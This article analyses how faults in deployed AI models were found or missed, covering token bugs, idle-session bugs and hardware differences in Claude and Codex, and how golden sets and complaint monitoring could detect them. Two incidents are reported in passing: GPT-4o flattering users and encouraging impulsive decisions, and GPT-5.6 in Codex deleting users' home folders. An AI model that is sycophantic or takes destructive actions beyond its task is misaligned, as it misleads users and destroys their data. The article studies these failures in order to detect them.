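Two more faults appeared in the last week of August. A misconfiguration deployed on the 25th occasionally made Claude produce tokens that didn't belong in the answer, such as Thai characters in a reply to an English question, or obvious syntax errors in code. Anthropic rolled it back on 2 September and added tests for unexpected characters to its deployment process. It hasn't said what share of requests the fault affected.

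This kind of fault is much easier to catch than misrouting, even at the same rate. English answers about refunds normally contain no Thai, so counting Thai characters produces almost no false alarms. If 0.8% of answers contained them, 96% of nightly runs would include at least one. The check takes almost no compute and needs no reference answer, but it can't detect a wrong answer in fluent English.

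The third fault was in the code that picks the next token. Anthropic used a faster, approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and a compiler bug sometimes made it return completely wrong ones. The bug depended on the batch size, the model configuration and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying problem.

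Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and rolled back the code on 4 September. User reports about Opus 3 led to a second rollback on 12 September. The company never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but rolled back the code there as a precaution and switched to an exact method.

Repeating the same questions at 2 a.m. might not have exposed this bug, because batch sizes depend on how busy the servers are. Spreading the 400 questions over the day would have cost no more and covered more batch sizes. The shop would then have to compare results from whole days, and would learn of a sudden fault a little later.

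### Faults in particular sessions or on particular machines

On 26 March 2026, Anthropic changed how Claude Code handled sessions left idle for more than an hour. When the user came back, the software was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, to save time and money. Instead, it deleted older reasoning again on every later turn, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. Anthropic fixed the problem on 10 April. It does not say what share of sessions was affected.

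The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Two unrelated experiments then made the fault hard to reproduce. One ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the fault in most command-line sessions, even in public versions.

To catch this regression, the golden set needed sessions that pause for more than an hour and then resume, because no number of one-message questions in new sessions could have revealed it. A test program could start 20 long tasks at 12:30 a.m. and send the next messages at 2:00 a.m. Each session would need enough turns after the pause for the forgetting to show, and the tests would have to cover the other ways of running Claude Code as well as the command line.

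The repeated deletions also stopped the software from reusing text it had already processed, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The head of the team behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, attributed a similar problem to an optimisation that hurt caching in long sessions, according to an announcement logged on Codex Resets. A test with long sessions could catch faults like these by recording the number of cached tokens, even if the answers were still correct.

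Anthropic later gave the faulty code to its code-review tool. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not. The company now plans to give the tool that wider access and to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code.

OpenAI investigated Codex in October 2025, after complaints grew around the launch of GPT-5-Codex on 15 September. Staff ran evaluations continuously but had seen no immediate evidence of a problem in their own use or in the main product metrics. Tibo (2025) reports in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that the team found several smaller causes but no single large one.

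OpenAI ran evaluations on each type of machine and found that some older ones gave slightly worse results, so it removed them. Suppose such machines handle a tenth of requests and get 85% of answers right instead of 90%. The overall score falls by half a point, or two items in a 400-item golden set. Running the whole set on the older machines would show the full five-point gap, about 20 items, but only the company that assigns requests to machines can run that test.

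Another regression was a bug in the code that restricts which tokens the model can produce. It could make Codex switch languages mid-sentence, and it affected less than 0.25% of sessions. A nightly run of 400 separate sessions would include fewer than one affected session on average, so a check for unexpected characters would probably need several nights to find the bug, and an overall score would never show it.

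A third problem came partly from how people used the product. When a conversation nearly reaches the maximum length the model can read, Codex has the model summarise it and continues from the summary. OpenAI's evaluations confirmed that results get worse with each summary in a session, and a growing share of sessions included them. Scores on a golden set of fixed conversations would correctly have stayed flat, because the deployed system handled each conversation as well as before. The shop would need to track the length of real conversations to notice that more customers were having ones long enough to be summarised. OpenAI changed Codex to avoid summarising summaries and added a warning about long conversations.

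The investigation missed at least one bug. *Ghost in the Codex Machine*, by an outside developer, johnzfitch, traces it to a security measure in version 0.43, released on 1 October. The measure removed settings that tell programs where to find certain software libraries. On some machines, tools that Codex launched then fell back on much slower code. In the developer's test, a calculation that should have taken 0.24 seconds took 2.71. The developer reported the bug on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day, 100 days after the release.

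In October, OpenAI had compared every Codex version from 0.40 onwards without finding a regression, probably because its test machines didn't depend on those settings. To catch the bug, the team needed to test setups like its customers' and time the tools as well as grade the results. More coding tasks on the same machines wouldn't have helped. The bug didn't change the model itself, and it can't explain the first complaints, which began two weeks before it shipped.

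### Problems the evaluations didn't measure

The bug in resumed sessions was one of three changes that led to the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026. Another was a new system prompt instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in the final answer, unless the task needed more. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, saw no regressions and shipped it on 16 April, the same day as Opus 4.7.

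While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The company removed the instruction on 20 April. It now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the Claude Code system prompt.

A drop of that size would trigger an alarm on the shop's control chart within a night or two, provided the golden set contained the kind of task that the instruction harmed. Anthropic's first evaluations evidently lacked such tasks, so running them more often would still have missed the drop. A drop would also have been harder to interpret because the prompt and the model changed together at launch. Testing the old prompt on the new model would have separated their effects.

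The evaluations did detect the effect of the remaining change. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort from high to medium because long pauses were making the program appear frozen. Its tests showed slightly less intelligent results and much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic decided the tradeoff was worthwhile and explained the change to users in the program, but reversed it on 7 April after they said they preferred the better results. More test questions would only have measured the loss more precisely. Anthropic needed to find out how much quality customers would give up for speed, perhaps by offering the new default to a small group first. It has since promised gradual rollouts for any change that might make Claude less capable.

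OpenAI's best-known failure also came after a positive test result. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* said that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. OpenAI completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it had decided something was wrong and changed the system prompt, and on Monday it began restoring the old version.

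OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes four kinds of checks the company ran before launching a new version of its model. The offline evaluations, which are fixed tests like a golden set, generally looked good. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group of users given the new version with those of other users, people seemed to like it. Safety evaluations mostly looked for harm caused by malicious users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it because the offline evaluation and A/B test results were good.

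None of the evaluations OpenAI used to approve the update measured sycophancy. A bigger A/B test would probably have made the update look even safer, since users tend to like being agreed with. OpenAI thinks the same preference helped cause the problem, because the update used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal.

Pairs of questions would have been a better test. In one version, the headphones customer asks neutrally about a refund on day 35. In the other, the customer insists that a refund is due and praises the assistant for being understanding. The correct answer is the same in both, so the shop can count how often the pressure changes the assistant's answer. OpenAI has added sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also said it would treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B test looks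 good.

### GPT-5.5 in Codex, May 2026

OpenAI has said much less about a fault in May 2026. On 15 May, Thibault Sottiaux, the head of the Codex team, wrote that the team was investigating reports of GPT-5.5 performing worse for some users, but that it had found nothing conclusive and its systems were "healthy". Editor J reports in *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* that Sottiaux announced the next day that the team had fixed two issues that "could explain" worse results in Codex over roughly the previous 48 hours.

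The status timeline copied in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) lists the incident as minor. OpenAI applied a remedy about eight and a half hours after the first notice and declared the incident resolved just after midnight UTC on 17 May. Editor J found no formal postmortem. In its statements, OpenAI didn't name the two issues or say what share of requests they affected, so readers can't tell which kind of question would have exposed the issues.

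A nightly test would have run twice during those 48 hours, and a weekly test would have had a two-in-seven chance of running at all. With the shop's fixed limit, two nightly runs would probably have caught a loss of 2.4 points or more but could easily have missed a smaller one.

Testing after users complain can miss a short-lived fault. *A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* compared the model's work on 21 coding tasks on two dates and found that it solved 19 on 5 May and 18 on 18 May. A difference of one task is well within random variation, and both dates appear to fall outside the faulty period.

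Status pages don't always help explain a drop in performance. On 27 October, OpenAI's *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) initially listed three affected parts of the API without specifying whether answers were wrong, slow or missing.

### What users and live traffic add

User reports prompted most of these investigations. Customers use the models at all hours and cover far more questions, machines and long conversations than any golden set does. But their complaints are hard to interpret. Both times, Anthropic had trouble distinguishing the first reports from the usual variation in feedback. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, joked about the May complaints that the explanation is sometimes "i got used to the current level of magic".

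A model provider can detect a small fault from complaint counts more easily than the shop can, because it handles more conversations. Suppose the shop has 2,000 conversations a day and 2% of them normally lead to a complaint. That is 40 complaints, give or take about six. A fault that affects 0.8% of conversations and spoils half of those gives eight customers a bad answer. If a quarter of them complain, the shop gets two extra complaints and won't notice. At the same rates, a provider with 10 million conversations a day would get 10,000 extra complaints, against chance variation of about 450. But complaints also rise for other reasons, such as a new model, a price change or a popular post about the model getting worse, so the cause can be hard to identify.

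Scoring live conversations has the same limit at the shop's scale. Even if an LLM judge graded all 2,000 of a day's conversations perfectly, the daily score would have a standard error of 0.7 points, about twice the loss from the fault, and changes in what customers ask would add more variation. Simple checks do better. If the 0.8% fault put stray characters in every answer it affected, a program reading all 2,000 conversations would find about 16 cases a day where it normally finds none. It would also catch a fault that lasted only from ten in the morning to four in the afternoon.

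Reports are more useful when a team can trace them to the system that produced the answer. During the Codex investigation, OpenAI released a feedback command that let engineers identify the hardware that had handled a reported conversation. With better tools, they were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day. They also trained models to predict, from details such as the software version, the time of day and the hardware, whether users would keep using Codex. The results gave some support to the finding that the older machines were worse. People may stop using a product for many reasons, so OpenAI's evaluations on each type of hardware provided more direct evidence.

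In August 2025, Anthropic had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. Negative reports jumped on August 29, the day of the load-balancing change, but nobody immediately saw the link. The shop can avoid part of this problem by marking every known change on the same chart as its complaints and nightly scores. It can also store the same technical details with each live conversation as with each test answer.

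Privacy limits such investigations. Anthropic restricts when engineers can read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback. The restriction protects users, but it kept the engineers from examining the conversations they needed to reproduce the faults. The shop should ask customers who report a problem for permission to read the exchange, because a complaint alone gives engineers little to work with. In *We notice the abnormal regression in behavior from the models*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user inferred from a usage display that the company was mixing three models on every turn. Someone who appeared to be OpenAI staff replied that they hadn't confirmed a cause and asked for session details and an example with private information removed.

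For a severe fault, a few detailed reports can be enough. Willison (2026) quotes Sottiaux's explanation of a handful of cases in which GPT-5.6 unexpectedly deleted users' files. Most happened when Codex had full access to the computer, without the usual protections. The model would try to change the setting that identifies the user's home folder so that it pointed to a temporary folder, then delete the real home folder by mistake. Ordinary coding tasks in a protected environment would be unlikely to reveal this. A test could give the agent full access to a disposable machine and check after each task that the files were still there.
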